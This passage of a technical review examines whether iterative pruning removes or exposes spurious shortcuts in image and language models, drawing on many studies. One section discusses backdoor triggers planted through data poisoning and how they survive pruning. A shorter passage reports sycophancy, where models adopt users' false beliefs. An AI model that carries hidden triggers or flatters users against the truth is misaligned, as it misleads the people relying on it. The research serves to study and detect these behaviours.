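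Repetition itself seems to help mainly against overfitting and bad labels. In *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 15,000 image classifiers, partly resetting some of them during training without increasing the total number of steps. One method shrinks every weight to 40% of its value and adds a small random amount. With no other protection against overfitting, this method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.8% to 88.8%. With well-tuned data augmentation, weight penalties and learning rates, accuracy was 95.0% without resets and 94.7% with them. Resets still helped considerably alongside those techniques when some labels were wrong. Wrong labels are irregular, so a network that loses them is unlikely to relearn them before it relearns the general pattern, which includes shortcuts.

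### Resetting or fine-tuning the surviving weights

Rewinding might erase a shortcut, because it discards the trained weights that encode it. Park and colleagues tested something close to this on Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images. In both versions, they learned the pruning mask with their debiasing losses, which give extra weight to probable counterexamples. They then fine-tuned the surviving weights for 1,000 steps in one version, and reset them to their starting values and retrained for 3,000 steps in the other.

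The reset network did considerably better than one trained the ordinary way, so the mask must have carried some useful information. But it remained less accurate than the fine-tuned network, which improved within a few steps. Training had apparently produced usable shape features along with the colour shortcut, and resetting discarded both.

The comparison may not isolate the effect of resetting. The reset version follows MRM, which normally retrains with the ordinary loss, while the fine-tuned version used the debiasing losses. If the reset version was retrained with the ordinary loss here, some of the gap came from the loss. Either way, the result does not support the idea that rewinding removes a network's shortcuts. A plain loop with rewinding lacks even the well-informed mask, and its surviving weights are retrained on data in which colour predicts the digit. Fine-tuning on the same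 data would not help either, because the network would start with the shortcut and nothing in the training would remove it.

### Retraining only the last layer

If an ordinary network has already learned the core feature, retraining it on new data might be enough to make it rely on that feature. To check whether ordinary networks learn the core feature, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet50 on versions of Waterbirds with different links between bird and background. They then tested each network on images with the usual backgrounds and with plain grey ones.

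| Training images in which background matches bird | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background could recognize the birds once the misleading background was gone.

Their remedy is deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method that outperformed PruSC on Waterbirds. It fits a new last layer to a small set of examples balanced across groups, with a penalty on weight size that pushes many weights to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI, where negation words are the spurious feature.

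These networks had been pretrained on large general collections, which may be where they learned the core features. So Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on stacked images in which an easy digit was the spurious feature. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a new last layer could still recover the core feature almost perfectly. When it always matched, recovery worked if the core feature was another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well if it was a photograph of a car or truck. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) offers a theoretical reason. If simple features are enough to classify the training set perfectly, a network can effectively lose the others, and then no choice of data for the last layer could bring them back.

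In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) asked whether the benefit comes from the new data or from retraining itself. Earlier studies had reported gains even when the retraining data seemed as unbalanced as the original set. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in each stage while keeping the amount of data constant. They also gave the ordinarily trained networks the images reserved for retraining, so that the retrained networks didn't have more data.

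In these experiments, retraining substantially reduced reliance on a shortcut only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and it did harm when they were less balanced. The earlier gains had come from hidden forms of balancing, such as giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong.

Retraining the last layer with DFR does not completely remove the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023), DFR raised accuracy on malignant ISIC lesions without a patch from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy on benign lesions without one fell from 94.29% to 77.72%. Some units in the last hidden layer responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. DFR kept some of these mixed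 units, so the patch could still influence the prediction.

Le and colleagues also found that DFR set 65% of the last-layer weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on ISIC. DFR is therefore a form of guided pruning limited to the last layer, where the balanced data determine which weights are removed.

### Separating the effect of pruning from the effect of the data

If new data for one layer can raise worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds, a method that both prunes and rebalances may owe much of its success to the data. PruSC's ablation points the same way, since fine-tuning on balanced images produced most of the gain without a mask. A crossed experiment could separate the two effects by starting from one trained network and treating it in four ways:

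| | Retrained on original data | Retrained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | A | B |
| Pruned | C | D |

If pruning removes the association, worst-group accuracy should be higher in C than in A, and the gap should last through later rounds. If balanced data cause the improvement, B and D should both be well above A, with C close to A. Pruning might also make balanced data more effective, in which case the gap between D and B would be larger than the gap between C and A.

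Park and colleagues' ablation on Colored MNIST nearly has this form, but they learned the mask for condition C from oversampled data, which already contained information about the exceptions.

A clean test would choose the masks from a network trained only on the original data and use the same masks in C and D. Otherwise, balanced retraining in one round would change the weights and so affect which ones the next round removes. The data sets would also have to be equal in size. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so a balanced subset contains 224 images, and A and C would need 224 images with the original 95% match. All four networks would need the same number of training steps. A fifth network, with a random mask of equal sparsity, would show whether it matters which weights are removed.

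Every group's accuracy, including the worst group's, should be measured twice per round, right after the cut and again after retraining. If worst-group accuracy repeatedly rises after the cut and falls during retraining in C, the association is coming back. A steady rise across rounds would favour the filter claim. The removed weights could then be restored in C and D, starting at zero, and training continued on the original data. If worst-group accuracy fell back to its level in A, pruning would only have suppressed the association.

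## What a change between pruning rounds can tell an observer

Worst-group accuracy shows what pruning does to a shortcut only if someone has already identified the shortcut. The diagnostic claim concerns an observer who hasn't identified it and must use the network, its data and a record of every pruning round to work out which associations to distrust. The fourth premise is that the record makes this possible.

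### Four signals

An observer could follow four things from round to round:

- predictions that flip, so that the network puts an example in a different class after pruning
- features whose influence on the output rises or falls
- weights that survive every round
- agreement between masks from runs with different random seeds, and so different starting weights

The last two are the hardest to interpret. When each round removes the smallest weights, a weight survives because it stayed large, and a strong spurious association can have large weights just as a core one can. A surviving weight also means little on its own, since *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* found that interactions between layers are crucial to forming shortcuts.

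Some agreement between masks is due to chance. If two random masks each keep 10% of the weights, about 10% of the weights kept by one will also be kept by the other. Once the neurons of the two networks are matched, agreement well above that level suggests that the data shaped both masks. But every seed uses the same data, so a background that matches the bird in 95% of the images does so in every run. That background should produce agreement just as a core feature does, so agreement can't distinguish spurious features from core ones.

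### Which predictions flip

The largest study of flips is *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* by Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019). They trained 30 unpruned networks, and 30 pruned networks at each of four sparsities. An image counts as flipped if the pruned networks' most common prediction differs from that of the unpruned networks. Each pruned network lost its smallest weights gradually during a single training run, so the four sparsities are separate groups of networks, not successive rounds of pruning and retraining the same network.

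The table below shows the results for ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet test images. The last column counts the classes, out of 1,000, whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average.

| Change to the network | Accuracy | Flipped images | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
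| 90% removed | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |
| None removed, weights stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |

The last row works as a control. Storing the weights less precisely removes none of them and hardly changes the accuracy of 76.68%, yet it produced more flips than removing 30% of the weights. Most flips at low sparsity may therefore have little to do with pruning. The same may be true of the affected classes, since about 50 of 1,000 would pass the test by chance at the team's 5% significance level. The numbers of flips and affected classes rise clearly above these baselines only at higher sparsities.

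The flipped images were already difficult for unpruned networks, which classified 39.81% of them correctly, compared with 76.75% of all images. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which had flipped. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20.05% of the flipped images and 8.90% of the others. Of the flipped images, 43.55% required a fine distinction, such as that between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. Several objects appeared in 59.15% of the flipped images and 39.53% of the others.

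Most of these are real difficulties rather than shortcuts. Images with several objects might help an observer find a shortcut, because a network could be recognizing canoes by their paddles, but such images were also common among those that didn't flip. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021) warns that not every image flagged this way represents a problem.

### Rare cases that are genuine

Rare groups were the subject of a second study, by Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*. The task was again to recognize blond hair in CelebA, where blond women account for 14% of the training images and blond men for 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. The error rates in the last column follow from the relative changes that the study reports:

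| Error | Unpruned | 95% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blond man classified as not blond | 62.65% | 67.9% |
| Blond woman classified as not blond | 19.09% | 26.8% |
| Other man classified as blond | 0.93% | 1.4% |
| Other woman classified as blond | 4.12% | 4.4% |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning sacrifices accuracy on rare groups to preserve overall accuracy. They emphasize that the rate of men wrongly classified as blond rose by 49.54%, compared with 6.32% for women. The pattern is less clear in percentage points. The pruned networks missed about five more of every 100 blond men, but nearly eight more of every 100 blond women, who are not rare.

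In both groups, the networks got worse at recognizing the core feature, blond hair. Blond men are the bias-conflicting examples in this data set, so under the filter claim, pruning should make the network better at classifying them. An observer who treated every decline in performance as the loss of a shortcut would be wrong about both groups.

More modestly, the study proposes using flips to choose images for a person to inspect. For each image, it counts how many unpruned and pruned networks vote for each class, then adds up the absolute differences between the two groups. If 28 of 30 unpruned networks and 16 of 30 pruned ones call a person blond, the majority hasn't changed, but the score is $|28-16| + |2-14| = 24$. A reviewer can start with the highest scores, without needing labels for gender or age. Attributes that were rare in the training data were overrepresented among the high-scoring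 images.

This requires images that the networks don't already classify perfectly. If both groups fit the training set without error, none of its images can flip. Ordinary networks fit nearly all of the Waterbirds training images, so an observer would need images from outside the training set, and these might include few or no bias-conflicting ones.

The CelebA counts also need some caution, because at least one of the following figures must be wrong. The 2019 study reports that 16.17% of test images flipped at 90% sparsity and that accuracy on those images was 50.41%. Errors on them alone would then make up 8% of the test set, but neither the pruned nor the unpruned networks had an average error rate as high as 6%.

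Predictions also flip without pruning. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a training example went from correctly to incorrectly classified during ordinary training. Networks forgot some examples often and others never, and mostly the same examples were forgettable in networks of different designs. A flip that recurs across seeds may therefore occur because the example is hard for any network to retain, not because of pruning.

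### Borderline predictions

Much of the bias in pruned networks seems to come from predictions that were uncertain before pruning. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) trained ResNet18 to predict 40 attributes of CelebA faces at once, gradually removed between 80% and 99.5% of the weights, and repeated each experiment with five seeds. Average accuracy rose from 90.4% in the full network to 91.5% at 98% and 99% sparsity.

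To measure bias, they compared the network's predictions with the true labels. For an attribute that is more common in an identity group $I$, bias amplification is

$$P(I \mid \text{attribute predicted}) - P(I \mid \text{attribute present}),$$

the group's share of the test images to which the network assigns the attribute, minus its share of those that really have it. If men make up 60% of the people with an attribute but 70% of those to whom the network assigns it, amplification is 0.10.

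Amplification changed little up to 90% sparsity, rose slightly between 90% and 95%, and rose more sharply above 95%. At the highest sparsities, its value in the unpruned network accounted for 73.2% of the variation between attributes. The share of uncertain predictions, those between 0.1 and 0.9, roughly doubled from the unpruned network to the sparsest one.

Two further experiments suggest that pruning moved borderline cases across a cut-off more than it changed which features the network used. When Iofinova and colleagues reset the cut-off for each attribute so that the network predicted it as often as it occurred, bias amplification almost disappeared at sparsities up to 90%. They also replaced the sparsest network's predictions with correct labels on the images about which the unpruned network had been least certain. Replacing 5% of the predictions lowered average amplification by 23%,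 and replacing 10% lowered it by 35%.

The dense network was much more likely to be uncertain about flipped images than about others. An observer could therefore find many of the flipped images from the dense network alone, using a fraction of the compute needed to run the loop. Pruning would be worth the extra compute as a diagnostic only if it revealed something that this uncertainty doesn't.

In the thesis *On the Utility and Effects of Efficiency in Artificial Neural Networks*, Iofinova (2026) summarizes the finding more broadly, as greater sparsity leading to greater bias, largely because of uncertainty in marginal cases. The thesis chapter on these experiments is based on the 2023 paper, so it does not independently confirm the finding. The paper's results also depend on the training set-up. In networks trained on a single attribute, bias was higher from the start and hardly changed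 with sparsity.

The most direct evidence on spurious features comes from a smaller experiment in the same paper. The team planted a spurious feature by turning images grey or adding a small yellow square. For blond hair and smiling, they altered 95% of the images with the attribute and 5% of those without it. For big noses and oval faces, which are harder to recognize, they altered 65% and 35%. The networks relied on the planted feature at every sparsity, and for some attributes, such as smiling and big noses, they relied on it slightly more as sparsity rose. An observer who expected pruning to remove the spurious feature first would therefore have failed to identify it.

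### Features whose influence changes

An observer could watch the features behind a model's predictions instead of the predictions themselves. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) gives an example of a ResNet50 whose predictions worsened as it was pruned. Visual explanations of those predictions increasingly highlighted a net pattern and a scaly texture, which look a little like reptile skin, so a spurious feature gained influence. Across the convolutional networks in the study, scores for how well such explanations overlap with the object rose or stayed the same as accuracy fell, so a better overlap does not guarantee a better classifier.

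*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) tracked the visual concepts that a network used to recognize parachutes. In the full network, the most important concept was a brightly coloured canopy against a clear blue sky. Removing up to 20% of the weights preserved the main concepts but slightly changed their importance. At 50%, the leading concepts were less specific to parachutes, and at 70% they were much less distinct.

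The full network's main concept already combined the parachute with the sky behind it. Even a precise record of that concept's influence would not separate the core part (the parachute) from the spurious part (the sky). At high sparsity, the concepts themselves also change between rounds, so the observer is no longer tracking the same concept.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to list the internal features of three language models, each with one to two billion weights, before and after pruning up to 60% of the weights without retraining. Rare features survived better than common ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features still had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth.

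In image networks, pruning mainly hurt performance on rare and difficult examples. The two results are compatible because a feature that is seldom active differs from an example that few others resemble. The language model was also badly damaged by then, with its perplexity (higher means worse text prediction) up from 64.2 to 333. Still, how often a feature was active, together with the sparsity, predicted its survival reasonably well, with an area under the curve of 0.796. An observer who sees a feature disappear might therefore learn only that it was common.

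A feature's survival didn't indicate its importance either. Borobia and colleagues switched off single features in the model and found about the same effect on the output for the 100 that had survived best as for the 100 that had survived worst. Autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds also had fewer than 4% of their features in common, so repeating the analysis would give the observer a largely different list to explain.

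### When survival is the warning sign

If pruning doesn't remove spurious features first, perhaps we should distrust the features that remain longest. Chen and colleagues' experiments with planted triggers are the best evidence for this reading. Up to about 90% sparsity, their pruned networks kept both their accuracy on clean images and their response to the trigger. The trigger outlasted clean accuracy only at the extreme sparsity described earlier, where it still worked on almost every image but accuracy on clean ones was close to chance.

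A network that put almost every image in the attacker's chosen class would produce a similar result. With ten classes, it would be right on about 10% of clean images, and the trigger would appear to succeed nearly every time. The reconstructed triggers are evidence against this explanation, because such a network would output that class without a trigger, and the patterns Chen and colleagues recovered were small but not empty. The method also worked on an attack that subtly distorts the images but leaves their labels correct. A trigger reconstructed from the pruned network succeeded 99.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for one from the dense network.

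The contrast between trigger and clean accuracy weakened after ten more steps of training on the poisoned data. An observer would therefore have to examine the network immediately after each pruning, before retraining obscures the contrast.

A natural shortcut would not leave the same trace. The trigger appears in 1% of the training images, so a network can lose the ability to do its ordinary task and still respond to the trigger. In Waterbirds, the network partly relies on the background to do its ordinary task. If pruning removed everything except the background rule, accuracy on images like the training set would still be about 95%, and the observer would see what looked like successful compression instead of a collapse.

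Other differences depend on the attack. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. When they pasted hats onto cats in ImageNet training images and left the labels unchanged, adding a hat to another image then pushed the trained model's prediction towards "cat". Some triggers work without any tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes "deer" more likely.

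The team's own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output on images with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training images contain it. The strength of the feature is then

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

the effect of adding one more such image. To estimate this for a small red square in CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The assumption is reasonable for finding a successful attack, but a strong natural feature may be a core one. Antlers are a good way to recognize a deer.

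### Small models as detectors of shortcuts

Research on small language models supports the idea that models with little capacity are left with shortcuts. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained a model with 4 million weights on MultiNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It reached 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for a model with 110 million weights. They then read 1,000 training examples that the small model had got wrong with high confidence.

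In 46% of these, the model wrongly predicted a contradiction, and nearly all of those examples contained a negation such as "not". In another 51%, it wrongly predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, and most of those pairs had many words in common. Both cues were already known to be spurious in this data set. The team also noticed a cue they had not been looking for. Negative words such as "dull" and "boring" often led the model to predict a contradiction. This comes closer to meeting the fourth premise than any of the pruning experiments, because people found a candidate shortcut by reading a model's mistakes.

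How well the approach works depends on the strength of the shortcut. In another experiment, Sanh and colleagues added a code to each example that gave the right answer with a set probability. When the code was right 90% of the time, the small model relied on it so heavily that its accuracy fell to zero on test data where the code was random. They then trained a larger model by adding the two models' scores, so that the larger one learned mostly from examples the small one got confidently wrong. This made the larger model more robust once the code was right at least 60% of the time. As the probability approached 100%, the benefit shrank because the small model made too few mistakes for the larger one to learn from.

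The size of the small model matters too. When it had 41.4 million weights instead of 4 million, the larger model trained with it scored 97% on examples designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, but only 28% on ordinary ones. At that size, the small model also learned valid ways of doing the task, and the larger model learned to avoid those along with the shortcut.

In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) had the same problem when they trained a small model first and then taught a large one to avoid its strategies. Accuracy was always poor and sometimes close to chance. Training the two together worked better. On a test of questions about images, where the usual answers to each type of question differed from those in training, accuracy rose from 57.65% to 68.44%. The researchers say that spurious patterns are not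 guaranteed to be simple. Some simple patterns are also valid, such as answering a "How many" question with a number, and they added a step to preserve knowledge of that kind.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives theoretical support for the order in which networks learn such patterns. It analyses a small network learning a rule that depends on two inputs jointly, when a simpler spurious feature is also present. With that feature present, the network fails to learn the rule from an amount of data that would otherwise be enough.

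A heavily pruned network differs from a small one trained from scratch because its connections were selected from a much larger trained network. The evidence from small models therefore applies only partly to repeated pruning and retraining. It still suggests that an observer should examine the confident mistakes of the sparsest network that performs well above chance, instead of listing what earlier rounds removed. Those mistakes would reveal simple, strong associations, and a person would still have to decide which of them were spurious.

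### Difficult examples can point either way

Pruning affects difficult examples most, so the role those examples play in learning a shortcut matters. Experiments in data pruning, which deletes training examples instead of weights, show that this role varies.

Researchers drew the same line through 100 CIFAR-10 training images of one class, 0.2% of the training set. They had ranked the images by difficulty, measured as the network's error early in training. When the line was in the 100 easiest images, the trained network almost never relied on it. When it was in the 100 hardest, adding the line to test images of another class made the network misclassify nearly all of them. The line can lower the loss considerably on a hard image, but it helps little on an easy one because the network can classify that image from the object alone.

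The same thing happened with text. Adding the word "never" to the 100 hardest contradictions in MultiNLI lowered worst-group accuracy from 67.42% to 1.04%, while adding it to the 100 easiest lowered accuracy only to 55.22%.

When a shortcut is weak, the images that contain it are spread evenly from easy to hard. Deleting a small share of the hardest images in each class therefore removes the ones from which the network learns the shortcut, even if nobody knows what the shortcut is. In CelebA, where some men but no women in the training data wore glasses, deleting these images made the network better at recognizing women with glasses.

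A strong shortcut changes which images rank as hardest. In Waterbirds, the usual backgrounds make most images easy, and the hardest ones are mainly bias-conflicting. Deleting the hardest images would remove the examples that teach the network to look at the bird. The researchers therefore used group labels to delete hard images only from the groups that contained the shortcut.

A difficult example whose prediction flips under pruning could be an exception that limited the network's reliance on the shortcut, or one of the examples from which the network learned it. Losing the first kind makes a network more dependent on the shortcut, while losing the second might make it less dependent. Without knowing how strong the shortcut is, the observer can't tell which has happened.

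### How many alarms would be false

Even a signal that favoured spurious associations could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a network has learned 1,000 associations, of which 50 are spurious, and that the loop flags 70% of the spurious ones and 20% of the rest. These rates are invented for illustration, since no experiment has measured them. The loop flags 35 spurious associations and 190 genuine ones, so the share of flagged associations that are spurious is

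$$\frac{0.7 \times 50}{0.7 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 950} = \frac{35}{225} \approx 16\%.$$

Deleting all 225 would remove more than five genuine associations for every spurious one and leave 15 spurious ones in place. The list would still be useful for deciding what to inspect, because a random selection of 225 associations would contain only about 11 spurious ones.

The same detector can look much better on a benchmark. If half of the 1,000 associations were spurious, the same rates would give 350 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 78% of the alarms would be correct. A test on a data set with one core feature and one spurious feature is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would perform in a network where only a small minority of associations are spurious.

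Repeating the loop would help only if its errors varied between runs. If the observer kept only the associations flagged in both of two runs, and the errors in those runs were independent, about 24.5 spurious and 38 genuine associations would remain, and 39% of the alarms would be correct. But rarity and difficulty are the same in every run. If they cause the false alarms, the loop could flag the same 190 genuine associations each time, and repetition would not improve the list. For half the alarms from a single run to be correct, the loop could flag at most about 3.7% of the genuine associations.

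### A fair test

A fair test would measure both rates on features that the experimenters know to be spurious or genuine. They could build many sets of images and plant several features in each. The spurious features should vary in how often they agree with the label, for example in 60%, 75%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the images where they appear. Each would need a genuine counterpart that appears as often and agrees with the label as often. Otherwise the loop could succeed merely by detecting weak or rare features.

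The matching can't be complete. If two features differ only in whether their link to the label will hold later, plain pruning can't use the training data to separate them. The features should therefore differ as natural ones do. A genuine feature might be a stripe on a bird's wing, and a spurious one a buoy in the water behind it. As a check, the experimenters would include a second group of features, all interchangeable marks, and decide by coin toss after training which ones count as spurious. Plain pruning should do no better than chance on these marks, and a better score would mean that information about the answer had leaked into the procedure.

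Each data set would need three kinds of run, with perhaps ten seeds for each:

1. Iterative magnitude pruning with retraining.
2. Random pruning that keeps the same share of weights in every layer, with the same retraining.
3. No pruning, but the same number of training steps, rewinds and changes in learning rate.

The second kind shows the effect of losing weights, regardless of which ones, and the third shows how many predictions flip from retraining alone. An observer should measure the network twice in every round, once after pruning and again after retraining.

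The experimenters should fix the decision rule before they see the results. One possible rule flags a feature if its effect on the output has fallen at least twice as far as under random pruning, in at least eight of ten seeds, by the time ordinary accuracy has dropped by one percentage point. The rule has to specify whether early loss or long survival is the sign of a spurious feature, because if both can count, an observer can explain any result afterwards. The experimenters could adjust the thresholds on some of the data sets and apply them unchanged to the others.

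An observer should also compare the loop with methods that need less compute, such as ranking examples by the dense network's uncertainty or inspecting a small model's confident mistakes. If these find as many spurious features with as few false alarms, pruning does not improve detection.

Measuring a feature's effect requires a list of candidate features, which an observer may not have. A separate part of the test would therefore give people only images. One group would see images whose predictions flipped during pruning, and another would see equally difficult images whose predictions did not. Neither group would know which kind it had. The test would compare how often each group named the planted feature.

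The experiment needs many genuine features, because false alarms matter a lot when spurious associations are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the loop flags fewer than 3.7% of genuine features, the experimenters would need to test about 80 independent ones and see no false alarms.

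## Whether the loop could find unintended proxies in larger models

The planted-feature test suits small image classifiers, which have one task and a known set of features and can be retrained in hours. A large language model uses the same weights for many tasks, and nobody has a complete list of the features it uses. It is also trained in several stages, each of which can add unintended proxies. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, fine-tuning adapts it to narrower tasks, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that a grader scores highly.

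*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work it takes to find shortcuts without starting from a list of known ones. The team studied models that answer questions about images, starting with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. The team then generated images with and without each suspected feature, and kept the 124 features that changed accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models. Confirming a shortcut took both human judgement and an intervention on the image, and only about 1% of the errors led to a confirmed shortcut.

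A separate difficulty is that the same weights can support both unwanted and useful behaviour. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) studied sycophancy in open-weight models, here meaning the tendency to adopt a user's false belief. They located a tiny set of weights that support this behaviour and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and the models largely kept their performance on standard benchmarks, but they also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

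The same link appears in unpruned models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a suggested answer 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a more credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. If a proxy and a useful ability depend on the same weights, a mask that removes those weights damages both. Shapira and colleagues also needed examples of sycophancy to find the weights, so their method was guided pruning. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) reports a related limit, that the benefit of removing neurons and attention heads linked to racial bias carried over poorly from one context to another.

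### What the loop would cost

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose that a model has 8 billion weights and trains on 15 trillion tokens. One training run then takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. A processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would need 500,000 hours, or about $1 million at $2 an hour.

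A loop of ten rounds, each removing 20% of the remaining weights, requires the original training run and ten retrainings, so it would cost about $11 million. The fair test described earlier compares three kinds of run with ten seeds each. If the three kinds share their first training run, the test would take 310 runs and cost about $310 million. Testing the leading models would cost more because they are much larger, and the cost of training grows with the number of weights times the number of tokens.

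Later rounds would not take much less compute, because ordinary hardware still multiplies by the weights that pruning has set to zero. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) found that pruning individual weights saved no storage or time when they ran language models on Apple processors.

Running the loop only on a later stage of training costs far less. The table uses the same 8-billion-weight model and the same prices. The assumed token counts are one billion for fine-tuning and 100 million for a reward model, which would cover 100,000 pairs of answers at 500 tokens per answer.

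| What each round retrains | One training run | Loop of ten rounds | Full test, 310 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model from the start | $1 million | $11 million | $310 million |
| All weights, in fine-tuning only | $67 | $730 | $21,000 |
| Adapters only, in fine-tuning | $44 | $490 | $14,000 |
| A reward model | $7 | $73 | $2,100 |

The cheaper loops can say less about proxies from pretraining, because no round repeats the training that produced them.

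Using fewer rounds would also save money. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) describes repeated recovery training as the challenge in applying iterative pruning to models with billions of weights. It cites a comparison that favoured one large cut followed by small steps. That schedule is sensible for compression, but it replaces the early rounds with a single cut, so an observer couldn't see which associations disappear first.

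*One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) points out that the loop adds little work where a system already retrains repeatedly. A company that retrains its reward model whenever new human ratings arrive could prune the model each time. Because both the data and the mask would change between rounds, the company would also have to retrain an unpruned copy on the same ratings to see which changes came from pruning.

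Adapters look attractive because they separate what fine-tuning adds from what the model already knew. An adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA .$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Any proxy the model acquires in this stage must come at least partly from the adapter.

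The sizes of individual entries in an adapter's matrices don't mean much, however. Multiplying $B$ by ten and dividing $A$ by ten leaves $BA$ unchanged, but magnitude pruning would then delete mostly entries of $A$. Removing whole directions of $BA$, weakest first, would avoid this problem, but it would preserve the kind of proxy that GRASP removes, since GRASP searches for it in the strongest direction.

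### What pruned language models lose

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) ran the closest test of the filter claim on language in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI while gradually removing its smallest weights, then tested it on HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs built to defeat shortcuts such as word overlap. Guessing scores 50% on HANS.

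| Weights removed | Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 59.8% |
| 20% | 84.4% | 55.5% |
| 40% | 84.0% | 54.7% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 52.8% |
| 70% | 81.8% | 52.2% |

Pruning the first 20% of the weights lowered accuracy on HANS by 4.3 points but did not lower it on ordinary examples. The pattern was the same for checking facts against evidence and recognizing paraphrases, though the declines were smaller. Removing 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads also left accuracy on ordinary examples almost unchanged, while accuracy on HANS fell to between 53.7% and 55.5%.

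The filter claim predicts the opposite, although this result doesn't prove that the pruned models used the shortcut more. BERT was not far above chance on HANS before pruning, and pruning may have destroyed the little it had learned about sentence structure. An unpruned six-layer model scored 52.2%, so limited capacity may explain much of the decline. *As easy as PIE* (2025) repeats the warning that pruning can make language models overfit shortcuts, but cites this study for it.

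Du and colleagues also report a result that supports the diagnostic claim. They measured each example's loss at five levels of sparsity and labelled the examples whose loss had low variance as easy and the rest as hard. These labels agreed 82.8% of the time with an existing division of MultiNLI into shortcut examples and hard ones. An observer could therefore learn something from pruning without already knowing the shortcut. As with the planted triggers, the sign of a shortcut is that it survives pruning, since the model's handling of shortcut examples changes least. But the method sorts examples and does not identify features, so someone would have to read the stable examples and work out what they had in common. An example can also be easy because its core feature is obvious.

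Stereotypes are another kind of association that pruning might remove. Rath and Maliakkal pruned three instruction-following models without retraining and asked them 12,148 questions about people. The questions never gave enough information for an answer, so the correct choice was always "unknown". In Mistral-7B, they removed half the weights with Wanda, a method that ranks each weight by its size times the typical strength of its input. Perplexity, the usual measure of text prediction, worsened by only 3.5%, but the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%. Guessing among the three options would give 33.3%.

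The other two models showed no such increase at that sparsity. At 70% sparsity, 47% to 59% of the questions that had never drawn a stereotyped answer drew at least one in five attempts. Rath and Maliakkal call this the emergence of new bias, but much of it could be guessing. Random guessing would produce at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts on $1-(2/3)^5$, or 87%, of the questions. Gemma-2-9b gave 33.2% stereotyped answers at this sparsity, almost exactly the rate for guessing. Only the Mistral result at 50% is clear evidence that a pruned model relied more on stereotypes, and none of the results suggest that pruning removed stereotypes first.

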